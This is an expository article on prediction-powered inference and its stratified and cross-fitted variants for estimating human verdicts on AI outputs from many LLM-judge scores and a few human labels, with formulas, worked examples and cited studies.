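# Stratified and cross-fitted prediction-powered inference for judges of uneven accuracy

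## Estimating human verdicts from many judge scores and few human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates an average when accurate measurements are scarce and approximate ones are plentiful. In the evaluation of AI systems, the accurate measurement is usually a person's verdict on an output, and the approximate one is a score from an automatic judge, typically a large language model with grading instructions. PPI takes the judge's average score over all outputs and corrects it using the judge's errors on a small sample that people have also graded. Stratified extensions of PPI correct the judge separately in groups of items where its accuracy differs. Cross-fitted extensions use the same human labels both to train or adjust the judge and to correct it.

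Suppose a company wants to know how often its AI assistant handles a conversation acceptably. It has a pool of $N = 200{,}000$ transcripts, and a judge scores each one at little cost, giving 1 for acceptable and 0 for not. Human reviewers are slow, so the company can pay them to label only $n = 400$ transcripts, which it picks at random. Let $X$ be a transcript, $f(X)$ the judge's score and $Y$ the human label, meaning the verdict a reviewer gives or would give. The company wants to estimate the average of $Y$.

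Averaging the 400 labels gives an answer with no systematic error but a fair amount of noise. Averaging the 200,000 scores removes nearly all the noise but keeps any systematic error in the judge, which can be large. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge on R-Judge, a public set of 568 AI-agent transcripts that experts have marked as posing a security risk or not. The judge marked about 65.5% of the transcripts as risky, compared with about 52.5% for the experts.

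Significance tests on raw judge scores can produce too many false positives even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026) simulated such tests in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and found that, for many numeric measures of agreement, the risk was highest in the range that researchers conventionally label "almost perfect".

### What the interval should cover

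A confidence interval is a range computed from a sample by a fixed procedure, and coverage is the share of repeated samples in which that range contains the true value. A 95% interval should have coverage of 0.95. On R-Judge, the judge's scores alone gave 90% intervals that were only about 0.066 wide and centred about 0.13 from the truth, so their coverage fell far below 90%. More judge scores would lower coverage further, because they would narrow the interval without moving its centre.

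Among methods whose coverage is right, the useful comparison is in labels. The effective sample size is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n \cdot \frac{\text{variance of the plain average of } n \text{ labels}}{\text{variance of the estimate that uses the judge}}.$$

If 400 labels plus a judge have an effective sample size of 500, the judge has saved the company 100 labels.

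The company also has to decide whether it wants to know how often the assistant did acceptably in these 200,000 conversations or how often it does acceptably in conversations like these. The first is the mean of a fixed pool, while the second is a population mean, $E[Y]$, for which the pool is only a sample. If reviewers labelled all 200,000 transcripts, the company would know the first exactly but still have some doubt about the second. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, on the questions in a test set, from generalized accuracy, on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not in general.

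### The PPI estimate

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the judge's average and add a correction:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr).$$

Here $\tilde X_j$ runs over the pool and $X_i$ over the labelled items. The second term is the rectifier. If the judge is too generous by 13 points on average, the rectifier comes out near −0.13 and takes those points off again. The proof that the estimate is unbiased takes two lines:

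$$E[\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}] = E[f(X)] + E[Y - f(X)]$$
$$= E[f(X)] + E[Y] - E[f(X)] = E[Y].$$

The proof holds however inaccurate the judge is, even if it flips coins or reverses every verdict. It does require that the labelled transcripts be a random draw from the same source as the pool, and that the judge be fixed in advance, independently of the labels that correct it. Under these conditions, a bad judge makes the confidence interval wider but not invalid.

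*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses simulations to test a related method for audits that may stop at any time. The simulations cover judges with a constant upward bias, judges with strongly correlated errors, and judges that all go wrong together on about 8% of items. The method's intervals stayed valid in all three settings, because their validity came from the random choice of items for human audit.

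For the width, suppose first that the labelled items and the pool are separate samples. The two terms of the estimate are then independent and their variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y - f)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}.$$

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this quantity, with sample variances in place of the true ones. It relies on the central limit theorem, so its coverage approaches 95% as the samples grow and may be lower when they are small.

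In the company's audit, the labelled transcripts come from inside the pool, which changes the formula slightly. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) gives the variance for the mean of the fixed pool as $(1 - n/N)\,S^2_{Y-f}/n$, where $S^2_{Y-f}$ is the variance of the human-minus-judge differences across the pool. This variance falls to zero when people have labelled every transcript. For the population mean, one adds $\operatorname{Var}(Y)/N$ to account for the chance in which conversations reached the pool. The paper uses $\operatorname{Var}(f)$ where $\operatorname{Var}(Y)$ belongs, but the two agree when the judge's scores vary as much as the human labels do. With 400 labels and 200,000 transcripts, these differences are small, and every version is roughly $\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)/n$. The numerator is the per-label variance, which is convenient for comparing methods at the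 same $n$.

PPI can substantially reduce the number of labels needed when the predictions are good. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested whether more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, with volunteers' image classifications as the labels and a computer-vision model as the judge. They needed 189 labels with PPI and 449 without it. In a test for deforestation in the Amazon, they needed 21 with PPI and 35 without it.

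Mozer points out that survey statisticians have known the formula for prediction-powered inference since the 1970s as the difference estimator. They used it when they had a census variable for everyone but costly interviews with only a few people.

### Choosing how much weight the judge gets

Plain PPI can also do harm. Its per-label variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y - f) = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + \operatorname{Var}(f) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(Y, f),$$

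which is smaller than $\operatorname{Var}(Y)$ only if the covariance exceeds half of $\operatorname{Var}(f)$. Below that point the judge brings in more noise than it removes, and the company would do better to ignore it.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the judge a tuning weight λ:

$$\hat\theta_{\lambda} = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,\bigl(\bar f_N - \bar f_n\bigr).$$

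This form starts from $\bar Y_n$, the average of the $n$ human labels. The bracket is the judge's average on the whole pool, $\bar f_N$, minus its average on the labelled items, $\bar f_n$. If the judge scored the 400 labelled transcripts higher than the pool, the reviewers probably got an easy batch, so the estimate moves down by λ times the gap. At λ = 0 the estimate is just the human average, and at λ = 1 it is plain PPI. The bracket has mean zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance.

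With separate samples, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y - \lambda f)}{n} + \frac{\lambda^2 \operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}.$$

This is a quadratic in λ, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y, f)}{(1 + n/N)\operatorname{Var}(f)}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^*}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1 + n/N}\right),$$

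where ρ is the correlation between human labels and judge scores. (When the labelled items come from inside the pool, the factor $1 + n/N$ drops out of λ*, which hardly matters for a large pool.) The gain therefore depends on the squared correlation. On R-Judge the correlation was about 0.59, with 100 labelled transcripts and 468 others, so the formula predicts an effective sample size of about 140. Martinon and colleagues measured about 143.

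Tuning can also give the judge partial weight, which can produce a lower variance than either ignoring the judge or using plain PPI. In one *PPI++* simulation, the label has variance 1 and the judge score equals the label plus independent noise, also of variance 1. When the pool is large, the per-label variance is about 1 with either human labels alone or plain PPI, and about 0.5 with λ = 0.5.

λ* is unknown in practice, so PPI++ estimates it from the labelled data. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic prove that for large samples the resulting estimate is never worse than one from human labels alone, but this guarantee fails for small samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that for normally distributed data PPI++ beats the plain human average only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. This threshold is just 0.05 with 400 labels, but about 0.24 with 20. They also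 show that using the same labels to choose λ and to compute the estimate introduces some bias, and that the usual formula can then underestimate the variance. In simulated audits on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming issues, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports a coverage shortfall of roughly the kind this would produce. Nominal 95% intervals from PPI++ had coverage of 89.5% with 20 audited tasks and 94.4% with 160.

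### A judge that is good on half the items

The company's transcripts can be split into two equal groups, or strata. Stratum A holds coding tasks and stratum B holds requests for open-ended advice. In each stratum, the reviewers accept half of the answers, and so does the judge. On coding tasks, the judge agrees with the reviewers 95% of the time. On advice, its scores are independent of theirs, so it agrees with them half the time by chance.

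The judge has no bias in either stratum, so comparing its average verdict with the human average would not reveal a problem. For yes/no verdicts, $Y - f$ is 1 or −1 when judge and reviewer disagree and 0 otherwise, so its variance is the disagreement rate minus the square of the bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states this result in terms of the judge's two error rates. Here the bias is zero and the disagreement rate is 5% in A and 50% in B, or 27.5% overall. Plain PPI therefore has a per-label variance of 0.275, which is higher than the 0.25 from the human labels alone.

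For PPI++ the covariance is needed. Judge and reviewer both say 1 on 47.5% of coding tasks, against the 25% that chance would produce, so the covariance in A is 0.225. In B it is zero. Since the averages are the same in both strata, the overall covariance is halfway between, 0.1125. Dividing by $\operatorname{Var}(f) = 0.25$ gives λ = 0.45, which is also the correlation, and the per-label variance is $0.25 \times (1 - 0.45^2) = 0.199$. For a very large pool and 400 labels:

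| Method | Weight λ | Per-label variance | 95% half-width | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 0.250 | 0.049 | 400 |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 0.275 | 0.051 | 364 |
| PPI++ | 0.45 | 0.199 | 0.044 | 502 |

Plain (untuned) PPI loses the equivalent of 36 labels. The numbers in this example are invented, but the SWE-bench audits in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* showed the same ordering. PPI++ intervals were modestly narrower than human-only intervals, and plain PPI intervals were wider.

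PPI++ gains the equivalent of about 100 labels, but its weight of λ = 0.45 suits neither stratum. The best λ would be 0.9 on coding tasks and 0 on advice. PPI++ therefore gives the judge half the best weight on code and adds pure noise on advice, where it raises the per-label variance from 0.25 to about 0.30. The overall correlation also obscures this difference between strata. Arawjo suggests as a rule of thumb that a judge is worthwhile when its squared correlation with people is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. This judge's squared correlation is 0.2025 overall, so an evaluator following that rule would come close to discarding it, even though the figure is 0.81 on coding tasks.

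Real judges' accuracy probably varies less starkly across kinds of item, but there are good reasons to expect some variation. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, contrast a question about the capital of France with one about the best way to cook a hamburger. A judge can check the answer to the first but has much less evidence for judging an answer to the second. They add that a correct answer may be easy to confirm from a reference work, while a wrong one may be hard to refute because a search finds no evidence for or against it. They therefore compute a separate correction, with its own λ, in each stratum.

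The company could instead use its 400 human labels to train a better judge for advice, or to rescale the scores of the judge it already has. However, the proof of unbiasedness requires a judge that is independent of the labels in the rectifier. If a judge had been fitted to reproduce the 400 verdicts exactly, it would make no errors on them, so the rectifier would be zero and the estimate would again be the raw judge average. The proof would still hold if the company trained on 200 labels and corrected with the other 200, but with half as many labels in the correction, the new judge would have to reduce the per-label variance from 0.199 to below 0.100 to make the estimate more precise. Cross-fitting uses all 400 labels for both training and correction by scoring each labelled item with a model trained only on other parts of the labelled data.

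## Correcting the judge separately in each stratum

StratPPI, the method of Fisch and colleagues, runs PPI++ inside each stratum and then averages the stratum estimates, so the company can use separate weights for code and advice instead of 0.45 for both.

### The estimator

The evaluator divides the items into $H$ non-overlapping strata and finds the share $w_h$ of all items that belongs to each stratum $h$. From each stratum, the evaluator then draws $n_h$ items at random for people to label, and $N_h$ items for the judge alone to score. The company's judge has already scored every transcript, so in the company's audit the $N_h$ items are the whole stratum.

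Inside stratum $h$, the estimate has the same form as PPI++:

$$\hat\theta_h = \bar Y_h + \hat\lambda_h\,\bigl(\bar f_{N_h} - \bar f_{n_h}\bigr).$$

The three averages are those of PPI++, now taken within the stratum. The overall estimate weights each stratum by its share:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{Strat}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h\,\hat\theta_h.$$

Suppose the company buys labels for 200 of its 100,000 coding transcripts and 200 of its 100,000 advice transcripts. Reviewers accept 55% of the coding sample, and the judge accepts 54% of it. The judge accepts only 50% of all coding transcripts, so the sample was probably a little easier than the full set. With a weight of 0.9, the estimate for code is $0.55 + 0.9 \times (0.50 - 0.54) = 0.514$. Reviewers accept 47% of the advice sample. The judge's weight there is zero, so the estimate stays at 0.47. The overall estimate is $0.5 \times 0.514 + 0.5 \times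 0.47 = 0.492$.

As with PPI++, each $\hat\theta_h$ is unbiased for its stratum's mean if the weight is fixed in advance, so the weighted sum is unbiased for $E[Y]$. This holds even if one stratum gets far more than its share of the labels, because the formula weights strata by $w_h$ rather than by $n_h/n$.

If the company also wants to compare code with advice, it needs separate corrections to avoid bias, not only to gain precision. Mozer shows that one pooled rectifier applied to both groups cancels when the analyst subtracts one group's estimate from the other's, which leaves the judge's errors uncorrected in the comparison. If the judge underrates code by 10 points and overrates advice by 10, the estimate of "code minus advice" comes out 20 points too low, and buying more labels does not help. A separate rectifier for each group removes the bias.

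### The interval and the best weights

Samples from different strata are independent, so the variances of the stratum estimates add up, each multiplied by the square of its share:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{Strat}}) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h^2\left[\frac{\lambda_h^2\operatorname{Var}_h(f)}{N_h} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}_h(Y-\lambda_h f)}{n_h}\right].$$

Here $\operatorname{Var}_h$ is the variance among items in stratum $h$. The evaluator computes the 95% interval from this variance in the same way as for PPI.

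Fisch and colleagues prove that the stratified interval's coverage again approaches 95% as the samples grow, because the averages in each stratum become approximately normal and a weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal. Estimating $\lambda_h$ from the same labels does no harm in large samples. The error in $\hat\lambda_h$ multiplies the difference $\bar f_{N_h} - \bar f_{n_h}$, which also shrinks towards zero, so their product is negligible beside the ordinary sampling error.

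The variance for the mean of a fixed pool also carries over, stratum by stratum. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, derive it for $\lambda_h = 1$, in the setting of a randomised trial whose essays or survey answers a language model scores. For a single group, their result is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{S_h^2}{n_h},$$

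where $S_h^2$ is the variance of $Y - f$ across the stratum. With 200 labels from 100,000 transcripts, the factor in brackets is 0.998, so the company can ignore it.

Each term of the StratPPI variance contains only its own $\lambda_h$. The evaluator can therefore minimise the terms one at a time, which gives the PPI++ formula again with every quantity measured inside the stratum:

$$\lambda_h^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_h(Y,f)}{(1+n_h/N_h)\operatorname{Var}_h(f)}.$$

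When $N_h$ is much larger than $n_h$, this is the slope of the least-squares line that predicts human labels from judge scores within the stratum.

The method also covers quantities other than means, such as regression coefficients, which minimise an average loss over the data. Fisch and colleagues correct the judge-based loss in each stratum, add up the corrected losses with weights $w_h$, and minimise the total. The variance formula then uses the gradients of the loss in place of $Y$ and $f$, and also involves the loss's average curvature. In the paper's algorithm, the plus sign in front of the judge's gradient should be a minus, as it is in the theorem.

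### What stratified sampling gains

StratPPI can beat PPI++ both because stratified sampling fixes how many labels come from each stratum and because each stratum has its own weight λ. To isolate the effect of the sampling, Fisch and colleagues compare PPI++ with a version of StratPPI that uses the same λ in every stratum and proportional allocation, meaning $n_h = w_h n$ and $N_h = w_h N$. They prove that in large samples the variance of this version is never larger than that of PPI++.

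The proof rests on the law of total variance. For any quantity $Z$, write $B(Z)$ for the variance between stratum means:

$$B(Z) = \sum_h w_h\bigl(E_h[Z]-E[Z]\bigr)^2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(Z) = \sum_h w_h\operatorname{Var}_h(Z) + B(Z).$$

A simple random sample may contain too many coding tasks by chance, and $B(Z)$ measures how much that can matter. Proportional stratified sampling rules out such an imbalance, so its variance contains only the within-stratum part. Substituting $n_h = w_h n$ and $N_h = w_h N$ into the StratPPI variance and subtracting the result from the PPI++ variance leaves

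$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda}) - \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{Strat}}) = \frac{B(Y-\lambda f)}{n} + \frac{\lambda^2 B(f)}{N}.$$

Neither term can be negative. Both are zero only if the mean of $Y$ is the same in every stratum and so is the mean of $f$. (There are two exceptions. If λ is zero, or if the pool is so large that the second term vanishes, it is enough for the mean of $Y - \lambda f$ to be the same everywhere.)

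With a large pool, the gain depends on how much the mean of $Y - \lambda f$ varies between strata. At λ = 1, where the judge has full weight, this mean is the judge's average error, so stratifying helps when it separates items the judge scores too generously from items it scores too harshly. A difference in human acceptance rates, such as 80% in one stratum and 20% in another, adds nothing to the gain if the judge's average scores show the same difference. Mozer and colleagues contrast this with ordinary surveys, where stratifying works best if the outcomes within each stratum are alike.

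Differences in bias matter only when they are fairly large. If two equal strata have average errors that differ by $d$, the between-stratum term is $d^2/4$. A 10-point difference gives 0.0025, about 1% of the company's per-label variance of 0.199 under PPI++. A 40-point difference gives 0.04, about a fifth of that variance.

This effect is easy to overrate, as a worked example shows. GLIDE, an open-source Python library by Martinon and colleagues, implements StratPPI among other estimators. Its tutorial *Stratified data* simulates an assistant whose answers contain fabrications at rates of 5%, 7% and 12% in North America, Europe and Asia, while a judge finds rates of only 2%, 4% and 5%. Using 400 human labels alone gives a 95% interval of 4.5% to 9.5%. StratPPI narrows it to 5.0% to 9.0%, with an effective sample size of 603.

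The tutorial presents this as a benefit of adapting to regional bias, but it does not run unstratified PPI++ for comparison. Putting the simulation's settings into the variance formulas gives an effective sample size of about 612 for PPI++ and about 618 for StratPPI. Almost all of the saving in this example therefore comes from using the judge, not from stratifying. The judge's bias differs between regions by only four points, and its correlation with the human labels is between 0.60 and 0.65 in all three.

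For a fixed pool, Mozer and colleagues find a small exception to the rule that proportional stratification never increases variance. If the judge's average error is exactly the same in every stratum, stratified sampling can have slightly higher variance than simple random sampling. The difference is close to zero in any pool large enough to be worth stratifying.

### What separate weights gain

In the company's audit, stratified sampling alone achieves nothing. Reviewers and judge both accept half of the answers in each stratum, so every between-stratum term is zero. The gain has to come from the weights:

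| Method | λ on code | λ on advice | Per-label variance | 95% half-width | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.049 | 400 |
| Plain PPI in each stratum | 1 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.051 | 364 |
| PPI++ | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.199 | 0.044 | 502 |
| Stratified sampling, one weight | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.199 | 0.044 | 502 |
| StratPPI | 0.9 | 0 | 0.149 | 0.038 | 672 |

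On code, the correlation between judge and reviewers is 0.9, so the per-label variance falls from 0.25 to $0.25 \times (1 - 0.81) = 0.0475$. On advice, the variance stays at 0.25, and the average of the two is 0.149. The same judge, with the same number of collected labels, now saves the company 272 labels instead of 102.

These figures use the best weights, which the company would have to estimate from 200 labels per stratum. In the advice stratum, where the best weight is zero, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.07. That error raises the variance there by roughly half a percent, so it barely affects the comparison.

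Separate rectifiers without separate weights would not have helped here, as the row for plain PPI shows. Mozer and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that kept the judge at full weight. They simulated trials with 1,000 participants, half in each arm, and four strata per arm. Across 810 combinations of settings, they varied the judge's bias, noise and overall accuracy, the sizes of the strata and the share of documents that people coded. Under proportional allocation, stratified sampling beat simple random sampling only when the judge's bias differed between strata, and differences in noise alone brought no improvement.

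For a large pool and proportional allocation, the gain from replacing a common λ with the best $\lambda_h$ in each stratum is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h\,(\lambda-\lambda_h^*)^2\operatorname{Var}_h(f).$$

In the running example this is $0.45^2 \times 0.25 = 0.051$ per label, which is the whole difference between 0.199 and 0.149. The expression is never negative, because using the same weight in every stratum is always an option. With the best weights and proportional allocation, StratPPI therefore does at least as well as PPI++ in large samples.

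The formula depends on the slopes $\lambda_h^*$, not the correlations, and the slopes can be equal even when a judge is much more accurate in one stratum than in another. For example, a judge's score might always be the true probability that a reviewer would accept the transcript, with scores near 0 and 1 on code and mostly near 0.5 on advice. The judge would be far more informative about code, but the slope would be 1 in both strata, because a transcript with a score of 0.6 would have a 60% chance of acceptance in either. Its average error would also be zero in both. With proportional allocation and a large pool, stratifying would then gain nothing over PPI++. The judge in the running example is different because it is just as confident about advice as about code, even though its confidence on advice does not help predict acceptance.

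The two kinds of gain can also occur together. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of coding answers and 20% of advice answers. The judge accepts answers at the same rates but chooses them at random within each stratum. The label variance is still 0.25 overall. PPI++ gives this judge a weight of 0.36 and reaches a per-label variance of 0.218. Stratified sampling with the same weight reduces the variance to 0.181. Setting the weight to zero in both strata reduces it further, to 0.160, because the judge's verdicts add no information about the labels beyond what the strata provide.

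The best estimate in that case is the stratified human mean, the weighted average of human labels with no judge correction. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, use it as their baseline to separate the gain due to sampling from the gain due to correction. They find that the correction adds little once the strata are ten narrow bands of judge scores. Comparing StratPPI only with an unstratified average of human labels would attribute both gains to the correction.

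### Simulated judges with different bias and noise

Fisch and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with two strata of equal size. The human label $Y$ followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in both strata. The judge's score was the label plus a bias $\mu_h$ and random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_h$. The judge scored 10,000 items in each run, half from each stratum, and the number of human labels varied. The researchers compared 90% intervals from human labels alone, PPI++ and StratPPI when the judge was equally accurate in both strata, when its bias differed between them, and when its noise differed.

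With equally good judges, StratPPI performed about the same as PPI++. In the other two settings, StratPPI gave much narrower intervals than PPI++, which was barely better than using human labels alone. Where the noise differed between strata, assigning more of the labels to the noisier stratum narrowed the intervals further.

The variance formulas explain why PPI++ did so badly. The bias and noise values in this table are illustrative and assume a very large pool and proportional allocation. With human labels alone, the per-label variance would be 1.

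| Setting | Bias in the two strata | Noise variance in the two strata | PPI++ | StratPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal judges | 0 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Different bias | +2 and −2 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Different noise | 0 and 0 | 0.1 and 10 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

In the row for different bias, the judge tracks the labels closely within each stratum. Across the whole pool, however, most of the variation in its scores comes from the gap between +2 and −2, which is unrelated to the labels. PPI++ therefore lowers the weight to 0.19. Stratified sampling with that weight would reduce the variance to 0.66. But because the gap no longer adds noise after stratification, the best weight rises to 0.8 in both strata, which reduces the variance to 0.20. Most of the improvement therefore comes from raising the weight, even though it is the same in both strata.

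In the row for different noise, the means are equal across strata and the whole gain comes from separate weights, as in the company's audit.

These contrasts are strong, and the simulation mainly shows that the method behaves as the theory predicts. With real judges, strata usually differ less, but StratPPI also gave narrower intervals than PPI++ on most of the real datasets that Fisch and colleagues tried.

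GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of Stratified PPI++ for Mean Estimation* provides a separate check of coverage. It simulates yes/no labels in four strata with a biased judge, samples 500 labels by proportional allocation, and repeats this 1,000 times for each of several judge–human correlations between 0.1 and 0.9. StratPPI's coverage stayed close to the nominal level at every correlation, and its intervals became shorter as the correlation rose. Each stratum had at least 100 labels, so the simulation does not test the small strata in which coverage can fall below nominal.

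### What the method assumes

The evaluator has to define the strata without looking at the human labels, but may use anything else, including the item's text and the judge's score. If the company tried twenty groupings on its 400 labels and kept the one with the narrowest interval, it would tend to pick a grouping whose within-stratum variance looked small by luck, and the interval would be too narrow.

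The shares $w_h$ must also be right. Fisch and colleagues treat them as known because a large enough unlabelled sample can estimate them as precisely as needed. If the company wants the mean of its fixed pool, it can find the exact shares by counting the transcripts in each stratum. For the population mean, those shares are only estimates, which adds $B(Y)/N$ to the variance. With 200,000 transcripts, this term is less than half a percent of the total variance.

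Outdated shares are more dangerous. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of coding answers and 20% of advice, and the company uses last quarter's shares of 60% coding and 40% advice when the current shares are equal. The estimate will centre on 56% instead of 50%, and the mistake will not show up in the judge's ratings or the human labels.

Finally, the proof assumes that the number of strata stays fixed while the number of labels grows, so every stratum eventually has many labels. It doesn't cover an evaluator who adds strata as fast as labels. With 400 labels, two equal strata would have 200 each, but fifty would have only eight each, from which the evaluator has to estimate an average, a weight and a variance.

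### Strata imposed after the labels are in

StratPPI, as Fisch and colleagues define it, requires the evaluator to decide in advance how many labels each stratum gets. But often the labels already exist, as in the example, where the company picked its 400 transcripts at random from the whole pool before anyone thought of separating code from advice. Fisch and colleagues leave this case to future work, but survey statisticians have long handled it with post-stratification. In the usual procedure, which Valliant describes in *Post Stratification and Conditional Variance Estimation*, the statistician draws the sample, sorts its units into cells with known census totals, and makes an estimate in each cell.

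The company sorts its 400 labelled transcripts into code and advice, applies the same estimator within each group to get $\hat\theta_h$, and averages the results using the pool shares $w_h$ as weights. Mozer recommends this approach to users of PPI, with strata based on the judge's predictions, and notes that it can be more precise than unstratified PPI.

The counts $n_h$ are now random. If the company drew a simple random sample, then given that 215 of the 400 transcripts are coding tasks, those 215 are a simple random sample of all coding tasks, and the other 185 are a simple random sample of all advice. *Stratified Permutational Berry–Esseen Bounds and Their Applications to Statistics* (2025) similarly states that in randomised experiments, given the counts and provided that no cell is empty, the post-stratified estimator has the same distribution as the estimator from an experiment stratified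 in advance.

The company can therefore use the StratPPI variance formula with the counts it actually got. With 215 coding tasks and 185 advice requests, the half-width is 0.039. If the counts were reversed, it would be 0.037, because the extra labels would have gone to advice, where the judge doesn't help. Stratifying in advance, with 200 labels in each stratum, gives 0.038.

Averaged over all the counts that might have come up, random counts cost a little precision. Writing $V_h$ for $\operatorname{Var}_h(Y - \lambda_h f)$ and taking a large pool, the variance is approximately

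$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h V_h + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(1-w_h)V_h.$$

The first sum is the variance under proportional allocation, and the second is the variance added by leaving the counts to chance. For strata of equal size, the second sum is $(H-1)/n$ times the first. With two strata and 400 labels, the increase is 0.25%, so the company's effective sample size drops only from 672 to about 671. With ten strata the increase is about 2%, and with fifty it is about 12%. An evaluator with existing labels can compare this increase with the reduction in variance that the strata are likely to bring. Stratifying is clearly worthwhile for the company, because separating code from advice cuts the per-label variance by a quarter relative to PPI++.

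The approximation is poor when some strata have very few labels. A stratum needs at least one label for an estimate and at least two for an estimate of its variance. *From Estimands to Robust Inference of Treatment Effects in Master Protocol Trials* (2024), which applies post-stratification to clinical trials, warns that unnecessary strata can leave cells so small that they degrade the estimate or its variance estimate. The usual remedy is to merge small strata with similar ones, using a rule that depends on the counts but not the values of the human labels.

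## Choosing the strata

An evaluator can group items by what they are, such as coding tasks and requests for advice, or by the scores the judge gave them. With a large pool, proportional allocation and the best weight in each stratum, StratPPI has a per-label variance of

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h \operatorname{Var}_h(Y)\,(1-\rho_h^2),$$

where $\rho_h$ is the correlation between human labels and judge scores inside stratum $h$. Strata by score mainly reduce $\operatorname{Var}_h(Y)$, because items with similar scores tend to get similar labels. Strata by task work mainly through $\rho_h$, by separating the items on which the judge is accurate from those on which it isn't.

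### One judge score per stratum

Suppose every item in stratum $h$ has the same judge score, $s_h$. The judge's average over the whole stratum and its average over the labelled items are then both $s_h$, so

$$\hat\theta_h = \bar Y_h + \hat\lambda_h\,(s_h - s_h) = \bar Y_h.$$

The correction cancels at any weight, so StratPPI becomes the stratified mean of the human labels. The judge's scores still determine which items go in each stratum and how large it is, but they no longer enter the estimate as numbers, so there is no bias to remove. A judge that reversed every verdict would produce the same strata and the same estimate.

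This case comes up in practice because Fisch and colleagues make each output a stratum when a judge can give only a few different outputs. The formula for the best weight then gives zero divided by zero, so software has to fill in a value. Liu and colleagues use zero, though any other number would give the same estimate.

We can check this on the company's coding tasks, where the judge agrees with the reviewers on 95% of answers and accepts half. Reviewers accept 95% of the answers the judge accepts, so the variance of the labels in that group is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$. They accept 5% of the answers it rejects, which gives the same variance. Splitting the coding answers by the judge's verdict therefore gives 0.0475 without any correction, the same as the tuned correction gave on the undivided answers, $0.25 \times (1-0.81) = 0.0475$.

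The two figures agree because a yes/no verdict has only two values, and a straight line can always pass through the average labels for both. A linear correction therefore uses all the information about the label that the verdict contains. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves the stronger result that, when labels and verdicts are both yes/no, PPI++ with the best weight reaches the lowest large-sample variance that any regular estimator can achieve from such data.

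If the company splits all its transcripts by verdict but not by task, reviewers accept 72.5% of the answers in one stratum and 27.5% in the other, so the variance within each stratum is 0.199.

| Strata | Judge correction | Per-label variance | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPI++ | 0.199 | 502 |
| Verdict | Cancels | 0.199 | 502 |
| Task | None | 0.250 | 400 |
| Task | Separate weights | 0.149 | 672 |
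| Task and verdict | Cancels | 0.149 | 672 |

Stratifying by verdict does no better than PPI++ here because each stratum mixes reliable verdicts on code with uninformative ones on advice. Stratifying by task alone does not help, since reviewers accept half of the answers in both tasks. The company needs to use both task and verdict. It can stratify by both, or stratify by task and use the verdict in a correction, with the same result.

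Strata can sometimes be based on the judge's confidence instead of the task. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) forms strata from equal-sized bins of the judge's confidence in its verdict. Confident acceptances and confident rejections land in the same stratum, so the verdicts still vary there and a correction can still have an effect. These strata would capture most of the difference between code and advice if the judge were less confident on advice. The company's judge is equally confident on both, so confidence strata would be useless for this audit.

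### Bands of scores

Many judges give graded scores, such as a probability that the answer is acceptable. Splitting the pool by exact score leaves a per-label variance of $E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid f)]$, the average variance of the labels among items with the same score. PPI++ with the best weight leaves $\operatorname{Var}(Y)(1-\rho^2)$, the variance around the best straight-line fit of label to score. The stratified variance is never larger, because the average label at each score fits the labels at least as well as any line does.

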